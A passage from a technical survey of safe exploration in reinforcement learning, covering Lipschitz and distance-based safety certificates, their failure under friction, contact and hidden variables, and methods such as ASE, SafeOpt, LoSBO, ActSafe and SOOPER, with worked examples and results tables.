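with weights $\rho_i$ set by the designer. The score is the negative distance from the centre of the predicted set to the nearest visited tile, minus a penalty if the set is spread out. In one of their examples, a visited tile is 2 columns and 4 rows away and another is 4 columns away. Unweighted, the second is nearer, at 4 against 4.5. With a weight of 2 on columns and 1 on rows, the first is nearer, at 5.7 against 8.

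For a quadrotor in a room, the distance function gives each position coordinate a weight of 5, speed a weight of 2, and heading and pitch a weight of 1 each, because position is the hardest to control. Choosing these weights requires knowing roughly how the controls act, so engineering knowledge answers the circularity objection. That knowledge doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. As printed, the formula doesn't wrap the heading around, so two neighbouring headings on either side of 180 degrees are 19 tiles apart, which counts as much as moving nearly two metres.

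The metric actually used assigns each tile a value instead of measuring a distance. The value is 1 if the aircraft has visited the tile, 0 if the aircraft's sensors indicate that the tile is safe, −100 if nothing is known about it, and −1,000,000 if a warning suggests that it may be fatal. The score of a set is the average over its tiles. The metric therefore uses direct information about danger, which closeness to visited states can't provide.

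| | Quadrotor avoiding walls | Aircraft holding altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | 300 steps of 0.5 s | 600 steps of 0.1 s |
| Runs completed, operative metric | 100% | 15.7% |
| Runs completed, proximity metric | 44% | 22% |
| Average run with random actions | 19 steps | 60 steps |

With the proximity metric, the quadrotor often circled endlessly or rocked back and forth. This kept it in familiar states, but it learned almost nothing about the room. In the other task, the controller moves only the elevator, a tail flap that affects altitude through a chain of slower variables. The operative metric covered at most the next half second, so it showed no danger until every available action led out of the safe range. The proximity metric did a little better because it discouraged drifting, but it still failed in almost four runs out of five.

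Tiles also have the covering problem. Mannucci and colleagues needed 480,000 tiles for the quadrotor's five variables and 390,625 for the aircraft's four. With 20 intervals per variable, the twelve-dimensional helicopter would need about $4 \times 10^{15}$.

### Analogies in place of distance

Someone learning to walk a tightrope between two towers can practise on a rope close to the ground. The ropes are far apart by any ordinary distance measure, but the same step moves the walker in the same way on both. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter use this example in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* to introduce Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE).

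The designer gives the agent two functions. For two state-action pairs $(s,a)$ and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$, the function $\alpha$ matches each next state $s'$ of the first with an equivalent next state of the second. If $s'$ is one foot farther along the practice rope, its match is the same point on the high rope. The function $\Delta$ limits how much the probabilities differ after this matching:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|T(s,a,s') - T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s,a,s',\tilde s,\tilde a))\big| \le \Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big),$$

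where $T$ gives the transition probabilities. For identical ropes, $\Delta$ is 0. If the agent's estimate for a practice step has an error of at most 0.03 and $\Delta$ is 0.01, it can use the same estimate on the high rope with an error of at most 0.04.

The agent must know every state a step could lead to, however unlikely. ASE therefore assumes a known minimum $\tau$ for the probability of any possible transition. If an estimate gives an outcome zero probability and the error is below $\tau$, the outcome is impossible. The agent considers a state-action pair for certification once its error is below $\tau/2$. It then discards pairs that it can't reach from the safe set, pairs from which it can't return, and pairs that might lead outside, and repeats this until nothing changes. To save effort, it tries only the actions it needs to certify steps along the most promising route to its goal.

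With probability at least $1-\delta$, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and its behaviour gets close to the best safe policy within a polynomially bounded number of steps. Roderick and colleagues stress that allowing a small risk at every step would be a much weaker guarantee, because an accident would become certain over a long enough run. Unlike SafeMDP's theorem, theirs allows random transitions that the agent doesn't know in advance.

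The price is a great deal of practice. After $n$ tries of one pair, the error bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,[\ln(2^{|S|}-2) - \ln \delta_T]}{n}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance that this particular bound fails. With 100 states, $\delta_T = 0.001$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the agent needs about 61,000 tries to get below $\tau/2$. If it has to rely on an analogy with $\Delta = \tau/4$, it needs about 244,000.

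In the experiments, the agent had to jump between islands in a grid world and between platforms in a simple video game. ASE and the other algorithms restricted to its safe set never reached an unsafe state. Unrestricted ones did so often, even though they had the same analogies:

| Average number of unsafe states encountered | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE (an optimistic learner that ASE builds on) | 85 | 83 |
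| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

ASE also took far fewer poor actions than the other safe algorithms before settling on a good policy. But the analogies in the grid world still relied on a distance, because two state-action pairs were analogous if they had the same action and their states were close. Only the platform game properly tests the new idea. There, two pairs were analogous if they had the same action, the same surface (sand, ice or concrete) and the same values for everything else except horizontal position.

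The platform game also shows how to avoid much of the circularity objection. The designer has to know that ice behaves the same everywhere, but not how slippery it is, because the agent can learn that on a safe patch. To compute a bisimulation metric, the designer would also need to know how slippery the ice is.

ASE's other requirements are demanding. States and actions must be finite, the agent must know all the rewards, including which actions are immediately dangerous, and it must start in a safe set where it can move around freely. The near-optimality guarantee also requires that every safe new action has some way back for which the agent can find a close analogue of each untested step inside its current safe set. With $\tau = 0.1$, "close" means that the probabilities differ by at most 0.025 in total. The agent must also assume that the $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ it is given are correct.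 If there is wind between the towers but none near the ground, a $\Delta$ of 0 is false, and the agent cannot discover this by practicing on the low rope.

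## Where the assumption fails on physical robots

Most of the methods so far rely on a limit on how abruptly conditions change from one state or action to the next. Friction and contact break such limits in everyday tasks. A robot's situation can also change in ways its sensors don't detect, so returning exactly to a visited state can bring a different result.

### A box that sticks, then slips

Suppose a robot pushes a 10 kg box across a floor. The box presses on the floor with $10 \times 9.81 = 98.1$ newtons. With a static friction coefficient of 0.5, the floor resists any push up to 49.05 N. Once the box slides, the kinetic coefficient of 0.4 applies and friction drops to 39.24 N. A push of 49 N therefore leaves the box where it is, while a push of 50 N accelerates it at

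$$\frac{50 - 39.24}{10} \approx 1.1 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

If the robot keeps pushing for one second, the box moves 54 centimetres. The difference in acceleration hardly shrinks as the two pushes get closer together:

| Pushes | Difference in force | Difference in acceleration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 N and 50 N | 1 N | 1.08 m/s² | 1.08 |
| 49.04 N and 49.06 N | 0.02 N | 0.98 m/s² | 49 |
| 49.0499 N and 49.0501 N | 0.0002 N | 0.98 m/s² | 4,900 |

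The Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least as large as every ratio in the last column. The ratios grow without limit, so no finite $L$ exists.

A small change in the state can have the same effect as a small change in the action. A push of 45 N does not move a box at rest, but the same box accelerates at 0.58 m/s² if it is already sliding at one millimetre per second.

A designer can replace the jump with a steep but smooth curve. Suppose the acceleration in this model rises from 0 to 0.98 m/s² over a hundredth of a newton, and any acceleration below 0.5 m/s² is safe. $L$ is then finite, at about 98 m/s² per newton. A test at 40 N finds no acceleration, so the margin is 0.5 m/s², and the test certifies pushes within $0.5/98 \approx 0.005$ N of 40 N. Working up from 40 N to 49 N would take about 1,800 tests, although none of them would produce any acceleration. Away from the steep part, the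 acceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per newton, so $L$ is nearly a thousand times larger than necessary almost everywhere. A local constant would avoid the unnecessary tests, but choosing one requires knowing where the steep part is.

### Contact, collisions and ledges

The distance assumption also fails for legs and arms whenever they touch something. A foot just above the floor carries no weight, but a millimetre lower it may carry the whole robot. In a collision, position changes continuously but velocity jumps. Suppose two robots roll towards a wall at 1 m/s, one a millimetre closer to it than the other, and each bounces back at half that speed. When only the first has hit the wall, their velocities differ by 1.5 m/s. Two footholds a few millimetres apart can also be on either side of the edge of a ledge, so that only one of them supports the foot.

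Such jumps also make it harder to learn a model of the robot. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, simulated contact with slightly springy surfaces and varied their stiffness. The stiffer the surface, the closer the contact comes to a true jump. Even in a simple system, higher stiffness alone sharply degraded training, generalization and data efficiency. They therefore question tests in simulators whose contacts are softer than those of rigid hardware. Many of the simulated tasks used to test safe exploration, such as hovering a helicopter or balancing a pendulum, involve no contact and so avoid this difficulty.

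One response is to assume that a different quantity is smooth. In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) note that common learning methods predict impacts and sticking unrealistically because they assume continuous motion. Their method instead learns the geometry of contact, including the distance between two bodies, which changes smoothly even when the motion doesn't. After training on 60 seconds of real-world data, it could predict realistic impacts and sticking without letting bodies pass through each other. A safe explorer might benefit from the same idea, because the distance to a wall can change by at most one metre per metre of travel. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore known, even though the robot's velocity jumps on impact.

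### Jumps in the dynamics and in the safety function

The effect of a discontinuity depends on whether it is in the dynamics or the safety function. SEE and the work by Bıyık and colleagues on a jumping robot use a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, so sticking and slipping can invalidate their certificates. SafeMDP takes the outcome of every action as given and needs only the safety function to be smooth. If the robot pushes the box towards the edge of a platform, a safety function based on the box's distance from the edge is smooth, even though the box's response to a push is not.

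If a robot's dynamics are smooth but it records only whether it has fallen, its safety function jumps at the edge of a drop. Measuring the distance to the edge removes that jump, but changing the sensor can't remove a jump in friction.

In controller tuning, the two kinds of jump can merge, because SafeOpt's score for a controller setting depends on everything that happens during a run, including slips and collisions. The score can also be extremely steep even when the dynamics have no jumps. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a number $a$ at every step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 if $a = 0.9999$ and grown to about 22,000 if $a = 1.0001$. Each step is smooth, but raising the setting $a$ by 0.0002 makes a stable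 system unstable.

Tokmak and colleagues expect non-smooth behaviour precisely in unsafe areas. If they are right, data from safe areas will tend to make the function look smoother than it is. This leads to underestimating $L$, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Hidden variables

Two situations can look identical to a robot's sensors and still differ in floor grip, load, battery charge or wear. Suppose the robot has pushed the 10 kg box with 40 N many times and it has never moved. Somebody then removes some of the contents, so the box weighs 5 kg but looks the same and stands in the same place. Friction can now resist a push of at most 24.5 N, so the same 40 N push accelerates the box at about 4.1 m/s².

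This is worse than a steep function because the two situations are at distance zero, as a wet and a dry spot are when the state leaves out moisture. The Lipschitz condition then requires identical outcomes whatever the value of $L$. The state is familiar and well estimated, but only from visits made when the box was still there. PI-SRL's car had a similar problem when its steering became noisier after the copying phase.

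Treating a hidden variable as random noise conflicts with the usual models, which assume that noise is independent from one measurement to the next. A load, for example, stays the same for hours. A hundred pushes against the full box produce a hundred consistent measurements, so a Gaussian process predicts the outcome with very narrow error bars. These would be reasonable only if the contents had varied from push to push. Slow wear causes a similar problem, since any two consecutive measurements agree while the first and the last may not.

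A better sensor can make a hidden variable part of the state, but the robot then also needs experience across that variable's range. Without that sensor, the designer can assume the worst values, such as an almost empty box and a worn tyre, and accept that the robot will be slow even when conditions are better.

### Can anyone know the constant?

Even if the safety function is smooth, the user still has to specify how smooth. SafeOpt needs $L$ and also an upper limit $B$ on the function's roughness, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that can be built from bumps shaped like the kernel. If the kernel has height 1, a function with a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, and one with ten such bumps, far enough apart not to overlap, has a norm of $\sqrt{10 \times 3^2} \approx 9.5$. The norm therefore depends on every bump, including those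 in places nobody has measured.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how SafeOpt and related methods deal with this. (Bayesian optimization methods use a statistical model to choose each test.) They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a limit from realistic knowledge of a machine. As far as they know, every earlier implementation avoided the problem by replacing the theorem's error bounds with a fixed number of standard deviations (usually two, three or four), which gives up the guarantee.

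To test whether the shortcut matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they first drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the whole function stayed within two standard deviations of the Gaussian process's prediction. On average, the function left that range in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, though the number varied greatly between functions. As they describe it, the measurements came from only a quarter of the interval they checked, so many of these errors may have been far from any data.

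They then ran SafeOpt itself. On one of the functions, it tested at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with two standard deviations. With the proper bound, there were no violations using the true norm, but 1,338 using an assumed norm of 2.5. The results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs each, were as follows.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, on average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
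|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

(Performance is the height reached above the safety threshold, as a share of the greatest height possible.)

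Being cautious about the norm therefore keeps many runs from starting. When the assumed norm was twice the true one, more than two thirds of the runs never got started, and even with the true norm almost a third didn't. The average violation rate also understates the risk on some functions. A user who guessed 2.5 would have had a violation in fewer than one run in a hundred on average, but in more than one in eight on the worst function, and could not have known beforehand which function the machine resembled.

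LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose informative tests. To decide what is safe, it takes a measurement $y$ at $s'$, subtracts a limit $E$ on the sensor noise, and applies the Lipschitz rule:

$$y - E - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

If $L$ and $E$ are valid, LoSBO never tests an unsafe input, and this guarantee is deterministic. The user can also adjust the Gaussian process freely, because a poor model slows exploration but does not affect safety.

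The clean result in the table depends on the value of $L$. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the function itself on a fine grid and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown machine. The experiments therefore show that LoSBO works well when the user has a good constant, but not how to get one. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation, and say that practitioners must judge each case. This seems right for a motor whose equations engineers have long known, but less so for a gripper in a kitchen.

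Tokmak and colleagues reply that in practice neither $L$ nor the noise limit is known, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still calls finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant "not trivial" and cites a 2019 report of safety violations caused by wrong settings of the Gaussian process. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) nevertheless describes using the Lipschitz-only method to tune the controller that keeps a real test vehicle on its planned path, and presents this as the method's first use on a safety-critical problem in the real world.

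### Estimating the constant from data

The obvious alternative is to let the robot estimate the constant. *PACSBO* (2024) does this for the norm, and Tokmak and colleagues developed the idea into an algorithm with a proof of safety. After each test, their algorithm

1. generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all measurements so far, up to sensor noise;
2. calculates the norm of each;
3. discards some of the largest, nearly 80 at most with their settings, and takes the largest that remains as the limit;
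4. raises the limit if a neural network's estimate or the previous limit is higher.

With few measurements, the random functions differ greatly and the limit is high. More measurements constrain the functions and tighten the estimate. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the limit was too low for only two.

The safety theorem requires the true function's norm to behave like another random draw from the distribution that produced the 1,000 samples. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution real functions come from, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. Even if the assumption holds, their settings give 99% confidence that a whole run stays safe with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.89$, which allows an unsafe test in about one run in nine.

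In practice the algorithm did better than that. On a synthetic function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt missed the optimum when it assumed a norm of 25 and made unsafe tests when it assumed a norm of 1, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks and over 30 iterations of tuning two controller parameters on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on the end of a rotating arm. Part of the improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small cubes around the tested settings, so that violent behaviour at distant settings doesn't block exploration.

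Other work estimates Lipschitz constants directly. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) uses historical data to obtain a constant that is valid with high probability. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) recomputes local constants at every step and leaves global ones to future work.

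*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) makes the limits of such estimates unusually clear. Its guarantee needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples. With 300 samples, a user can be 95% confident that the estimate fails for less than 1% of cases. But these are cases drawn from the same distribution as the samples. A safe explorer wants to apply the constant just outside the region where it collected its data, and the theorem says nothing about those cases.

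If the robot pushes the box with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 49 N, the acceleration is zero every time, so the estimate is $L = 0$ and every push is wrongly classed as safe, however hard. Fiedler and colleagues also object that the robot can't deliberately seek out steep places to improve its estimate, because the tests that measure $L$ must themselves be safe.

### Safe Stochastic Explorer: random motion and unknown objects

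*Safe Stochastic Explorer* addresses several of these problems together. The robot has a goal to reach, its movements are partly random, and it learns the safety function $q$ with a Gaussian process. Here $q$ measures danger, so a state is unsafe if $q$ is *above* a threshold $q_T$.

In a continuous space, two safe states can have an unsafe stretch between them. Suppose both are exactly at the threshold and a distance $d$ apart. On the way from one to the other, $q$ can rise at rate $L$ for at most half the distance, because it has to come down again by the end. It can therefore exceed the threshold by at most $Ld/2$. To rule this out, the planner accepts only states that satisfy

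$$q(x) \le q_T - \frac{L\,d_{\max}}{2},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the longest step. With a threshold of 4, an $L$ of 2 per metre and steps of half a metre, the planner has to use 3.5. The argument assumes a direct path, so a robot that slides sideways between the two states can still get into trouble.

The condition is hard to meet when danger rises steeply. In the simulated terrain, a hazard at distance $r$ contributes $1/(r^2 + 1/c)$ to $q$, where $c$ is the contribution at the hazard's centre. With $c = 10$, the steepest slope is about 20 per unit of distance. For steps of 0.5, the planner would have to subtract about 5 from a threshold of 4, and no state would qualify. Steps of 0.05 reduce the deduction to 0.5. Strictly, $q$ has no Lipschitz constant, because each hazard's contribution drops abruptly to zero at a cutoff radius. With a cutoff of 2, the drop is only about 0.24, too small to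 matter against a threshold of 4.

When motion on a grid is random, the planner accepts a new state only if some action can lead there and every possible outcome of that action is safe and allows a return. In a continuous space, the planner assumes the landing point follows a Gaussian distribution around the intended point, and uses the largest spread of any move aimed at that point. It then estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the danger over this distribution and requires $\mu + \beta\sigma \le q_T$.

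A large $\beta$ can prevent the robot from finding a new target. Each time this happens, an optional relaxation multiplies $\beta$ by 0.99, down to a minimum of 1.45. If the danger followed a normal distribution, a check at that minimum would allow a 7% chance of exceeding the threshold. The continuous version also drops the requirement of a safe return, so the robot may get stuck.

The simulations compared the method with an earlier one that ignores randomness when assessing safety. On the grid, the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise moved diagonally to one side or the other. In the continuous terrain, it took steps of 0.5 units with random errors of about 0.3 units in each direction, while a single hazard was unsafe only within 0.5 units of its centre.

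| Simulation | Method | Reached the goal safely | Violated the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 runs | Earlier method | 42% | 50% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 6.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88% | 9.9% |
| Unknown objects, 55 runs | Earlier method | 36% | 51% |
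| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less assumed randomness | 82% | 3.6% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more assumed randomness | 76% | 0% |

On the continuous terrain, the relaxation produced 77 more successful runs but also 13 more violations. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious a violation is. It might suit a warehouse robot that occasionally gets a wheel stuck, but few operators would accept it for a rover on Mars.

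In the object task, a robot arm has to push its way across a table full of containers that look the same but differ in two hidden variables, mass (0.25 to 5 kg) and centre of mass. Tipping a container too far counts as a violation. The robot keeps a separate Gaussian process for each container, based on the arm's position relative to it, so what the robot learns about a container stays useful after the container moves. The method treats a container's unknown response to a push as random motion.

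The tipping angle is a poor signal for a cautious learner because it stays at zero until the arm makes contact. The designers therefore made the safety function more regular by adding a term that rises smoothly as the arm approaches a container. This gives the Gaussian process a slope to learn from before anything tips, but the slope is the same for stable and top-heavy containers.

They repeated the task on a real arm with a spatula, using crisp tubes filled with varying amounts of rocks and foam. The arm reached the far side without tipping any tube beyond the limit, in both an easy arrangement and a harder, more crowded one. A simple controller that went straight for the goal knocked tubes over. This is encouraging evidence that the method can cope with real contact, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs, and the simple controller made no attempt to be safe.

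### What a count of zero supports

Pecka and Svoboda (2014) say in *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* that absolute safety seems unachievable in a continuous and random real world. Recent hardware results without violations are consistent with this. Tokmak and colleagues report only safe tests on their pendulum, CoLSafe tuned a seven-jointed arm without failures, and the arm with the spatula kept every tube within its limit. A robot with a failure rate above zero can still complete a series of trials without a violation, and the length of the series determines how high that rate could be.

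If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So the 80 clean runs on the grid are compatible with a true failure rate of one run in 27. They are still very strong evidence that the method is safer than the earlier one, which failed in 65% of its runs. The evidence for a difference between the two versions of the object task is much weaker. If the more cautious version had the same true failure rate as the other, 3.6%, it would still complete 55 runs without a violation about 13% of the time.

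The shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues criticise could easily pass a small test. It caused a violation in 3.95% of runs on average, so an engineer who tried it once on each of 20 such functions would have a 45% chance of seeing no violation. This may help explain how using two standard deviations gained a good reputation in robotics even though it is unsafe by SafeOpt's own standard.

What counts as a trial is also unclear for a learning robot. The 30 iterations on the pendulum belong to one run, in which each test depended on the results of earlier ones. If the tests were independent, the upper limit on the chance that a test is unsafe would be 9.5%. If the whole run counts as one trial, the upper limit on the chance that a run contains an unsafe test is 95%, which is almost no information.

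The formula also assumes that future trials resemble the past ones. Trials in the same laboratory share a floor, a battery and a set of tyres, so they can't reveal failures that happen only when a hidden variable changes from its value during the tests. Testing on several floors with different loads would support a broader claim than the same number of trials under one set of conditions, even though the formula gives the same upper limit for both.

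## Learned model uncertainty in place of distance

A robot that steers by camera receives thousands of pixel values at every step, far too many to cover with stored states or tiles. Recent methods for such robots usually train several neural networks to predict the result of each action, then compare the predictions. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this disagreement to define a "sufficiently certain set" of state-action pairs where the model counts as accurate. As in E3, "known" means well estimated, but the agent infers it from agreement between networks instead of counting visits.

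### ActSafe: a safe set of policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) certifies whole policies instead of states. Each step has a cost, such as 1 for a collision, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a budget $d$. This guarantee is weaker than SafeMDP's. With a budget of 25, a policy that causes no collisions in half of its episodes and 50 in each of the others counts as safe.

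The theoretical version models the dynamics with a Gaussian process. After $n$ episodes, the model gives a predicted next state and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(s,a)$ for every state-action pair. A function counts as plausible if it stays within $\beta_n\sigma_n(s,a)$ of the prediction everywhere. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics are plausible after every episode. ActSafe starts from a set of policies that somebody has already established as safe, and repeats three steps:

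1. For each policy $\pi'$ in the safe set, it finds $P_n(\pi')$, the highest expected cost under any plausible dynamics.
2. It adds a new policy $\pi$ if $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$ for some $\pi'$ already in the set.
3. It picks the safe policy with the greatest total uncertainty $\sigma_n$ along its predicted path, runs it for an episode and updates the model.

In the third step, ActSafe predicts the path using the plausible dynamics that make the total uncertainty largest. So it is optimistic about what it will learn and pessimistic about cost. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises reward within the safe set.

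The term $D$ limits how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, then

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\min(L_c\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}) + T\,C_{\max}\min\!\big(L_f\Delta_t/\sigma_w,\,1\big)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step, $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The second step therefore applies the same Lipschitz certificate to policies. It is so strict that with 1,000 steps, a budget of 25, noise of 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, the two policies may differ by at most 0.0000025 in every action, even if $\pi'$ has zero cost.

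The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs is safe. After finitely many episodes, ActSafe finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it could reach by repeating the second step. The number of episodes required grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

### What lapses with neural networks

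As and colleagues concede that the second step is hard to carry out in continuous spaces. In practice, they accept any policy whose expected cost is at most $d$ for all dynamics that are plausible under the latest model. They describe these policies as a subset of the original safe set, but that doesn't follow, because a policy that differs greatly from all earlier ones can pass the new test. Every policy that passes is still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible ones. The test uses neither $D$ nor a Lipschitz constant, so safety now depends on the model's calibration.

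For a Gaussian process, calibration follows from the assumption that the dynamics have a norm of at most $B$ in the kernel's function space. For camera images, As and colleagues use an ensemble of recurrent state space models (RSSMs). An RSSM compresses what the robot has seen into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. Several of the theorem's conditions then no longer hold:

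| In the theorem | With neural networks |
|---|---|
| The true dynamics are probably among the plausible functions | The only plausible functions are the few networks in the ensemble, and the true dynamics almost certainly match none of them |
| The planner finds the worst plausible cost | The planner adds $\lambda$ times the disagreement to the predicted cost, and the designer tunes $\lambda$ |
| The agent starts with policies that are already safe | The agent first collects data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour |
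| The agent observes the full state | The agent infers a state from images |
| The planner finds the best policy in the safe set | The planner uses an approximate optimiser whose own guarantee requires unbiased estimates, which it doesn't have |

### Benchmarks and violations

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two small simulated systems, and then with neural networks on tasks with camera images.

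| Task | Cost budget per episode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Gaussian process) | 0 | No cost during ten episodes of exploration |
| Cart and pole (Gaussian process) | 0.75 | No cost during ten episodes of exploration |
| Three Safety-Gym navigation tasks (images) | 25 | Far fewer violations than three competing methods |
| The same tasks with sparse rewards (images) | 25 | One violation, in the task of driving to a goal |

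With Gaussian processes, a version that planned with the average prediction and ignored uncertainty was unsafe on both systems. This is good evidence that pessimism matters. However, the theorem doesn't strictly cover the pendulum, because Gaussian noise gives every policy some chance of exceeding the speed limit and therefore a nonzero expected cost.

For the image tasks, As and colleagues mostly plot average costs and don't count violations. ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that violated the constraints more. On a sparse-reward version of the cart and pole, ActSafe learned the task after a million exploration steps, while an unconstrained explorer needed 1.25 million, probably because it also spent time in unsafe regions.

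The warm-up is only 4% of the five million training steps, but that is still 200 full episodes, which might well be the most dangerous ones on a real robot. For this phase, As and colleagues suggest using a simulator. They tested this by training for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then changing the motor or the friction. Without pessimism, the agent sometimes exceeded its budget after the change.

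### Successors on a real race car

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on ActSafe, write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that heuristics for finding the worst plausible cost lose the original guarantees. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ random functions from a Gaussian process, trims them to fit the data, and requires a policy to stay within a tightened budget under all of them. If $M$ is large enough, at least one function is probably within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics, and the tightening covers the remaining gap.

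The proof requires

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-\exp(-d_x(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)))\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With four variables, $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is almost 200 million functions even if $\phi(\zeta)$ is zero. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case bound and report that far fewer are enough in practice, so the safety of their experiments doesn't follow from the theorem.

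*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines an ensemble with a cautious policy from a simulator or earlier data. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the forecast is 16, the cautious policy takes over because the total of 26 exceeds the budget. The forecast includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty at each step. For a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, $\beta = 3$ and costs of at most 1, the proof uses a $\lambda$ of about 8,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 9 to the cost of every step, which is probably why designers prefer to tune the penalty.

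SOOPER and SBSRL both replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks for a remote-controlled car that makes 60 decisions a second and must drive around tyres. SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its cautious policy and met the constraint throughout learning, on average over five runs. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and also stayed within its limit, on average over three runs, while a version that ignored the spread of the ensemble had higher costs. These results are impressive for hardware this fast, but even if every run had been free of violations, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs with a violation would be 45% for SOOPER and 63% for SBSRL. In SBSRL's test, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a light bump added little to it.

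### A safety policy trained in simulation

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) estimate risk without a model of the dynamics. They first train a safety policy in simulation, where the agent can start anywhere and crashes do no harm. A second policy then learns to reach goals, and the safety policy takes over when the estimated risk is high.

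The safety policy earns a reward of 1 per step in a set of comfortable states, such as those with a nearly upright pole. If it reaches these states after $k$ steps and stays there, its total discounted reward is $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a prediction of 74 means about 30 steps to safety, and 49 means about 70. Networks called critics predict the distribution of this total, and the agent averages the worst 10% of outcomes. A second group of critics predicts how close the safety policy will come to a failure. If the predicted margin is too small, the agent assigns the maximum risk.

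In the cart-and-pole task, the safety policy takes over when the estimate exceeds 70 steps. It hands control back when the estimate for the goal policy's proposed action falls below 30. The gap between these thresholds favours the more trusted policy.

| | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Steps per run | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Most mistakes in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Fewest mistakes in any run | 0 | 0 |

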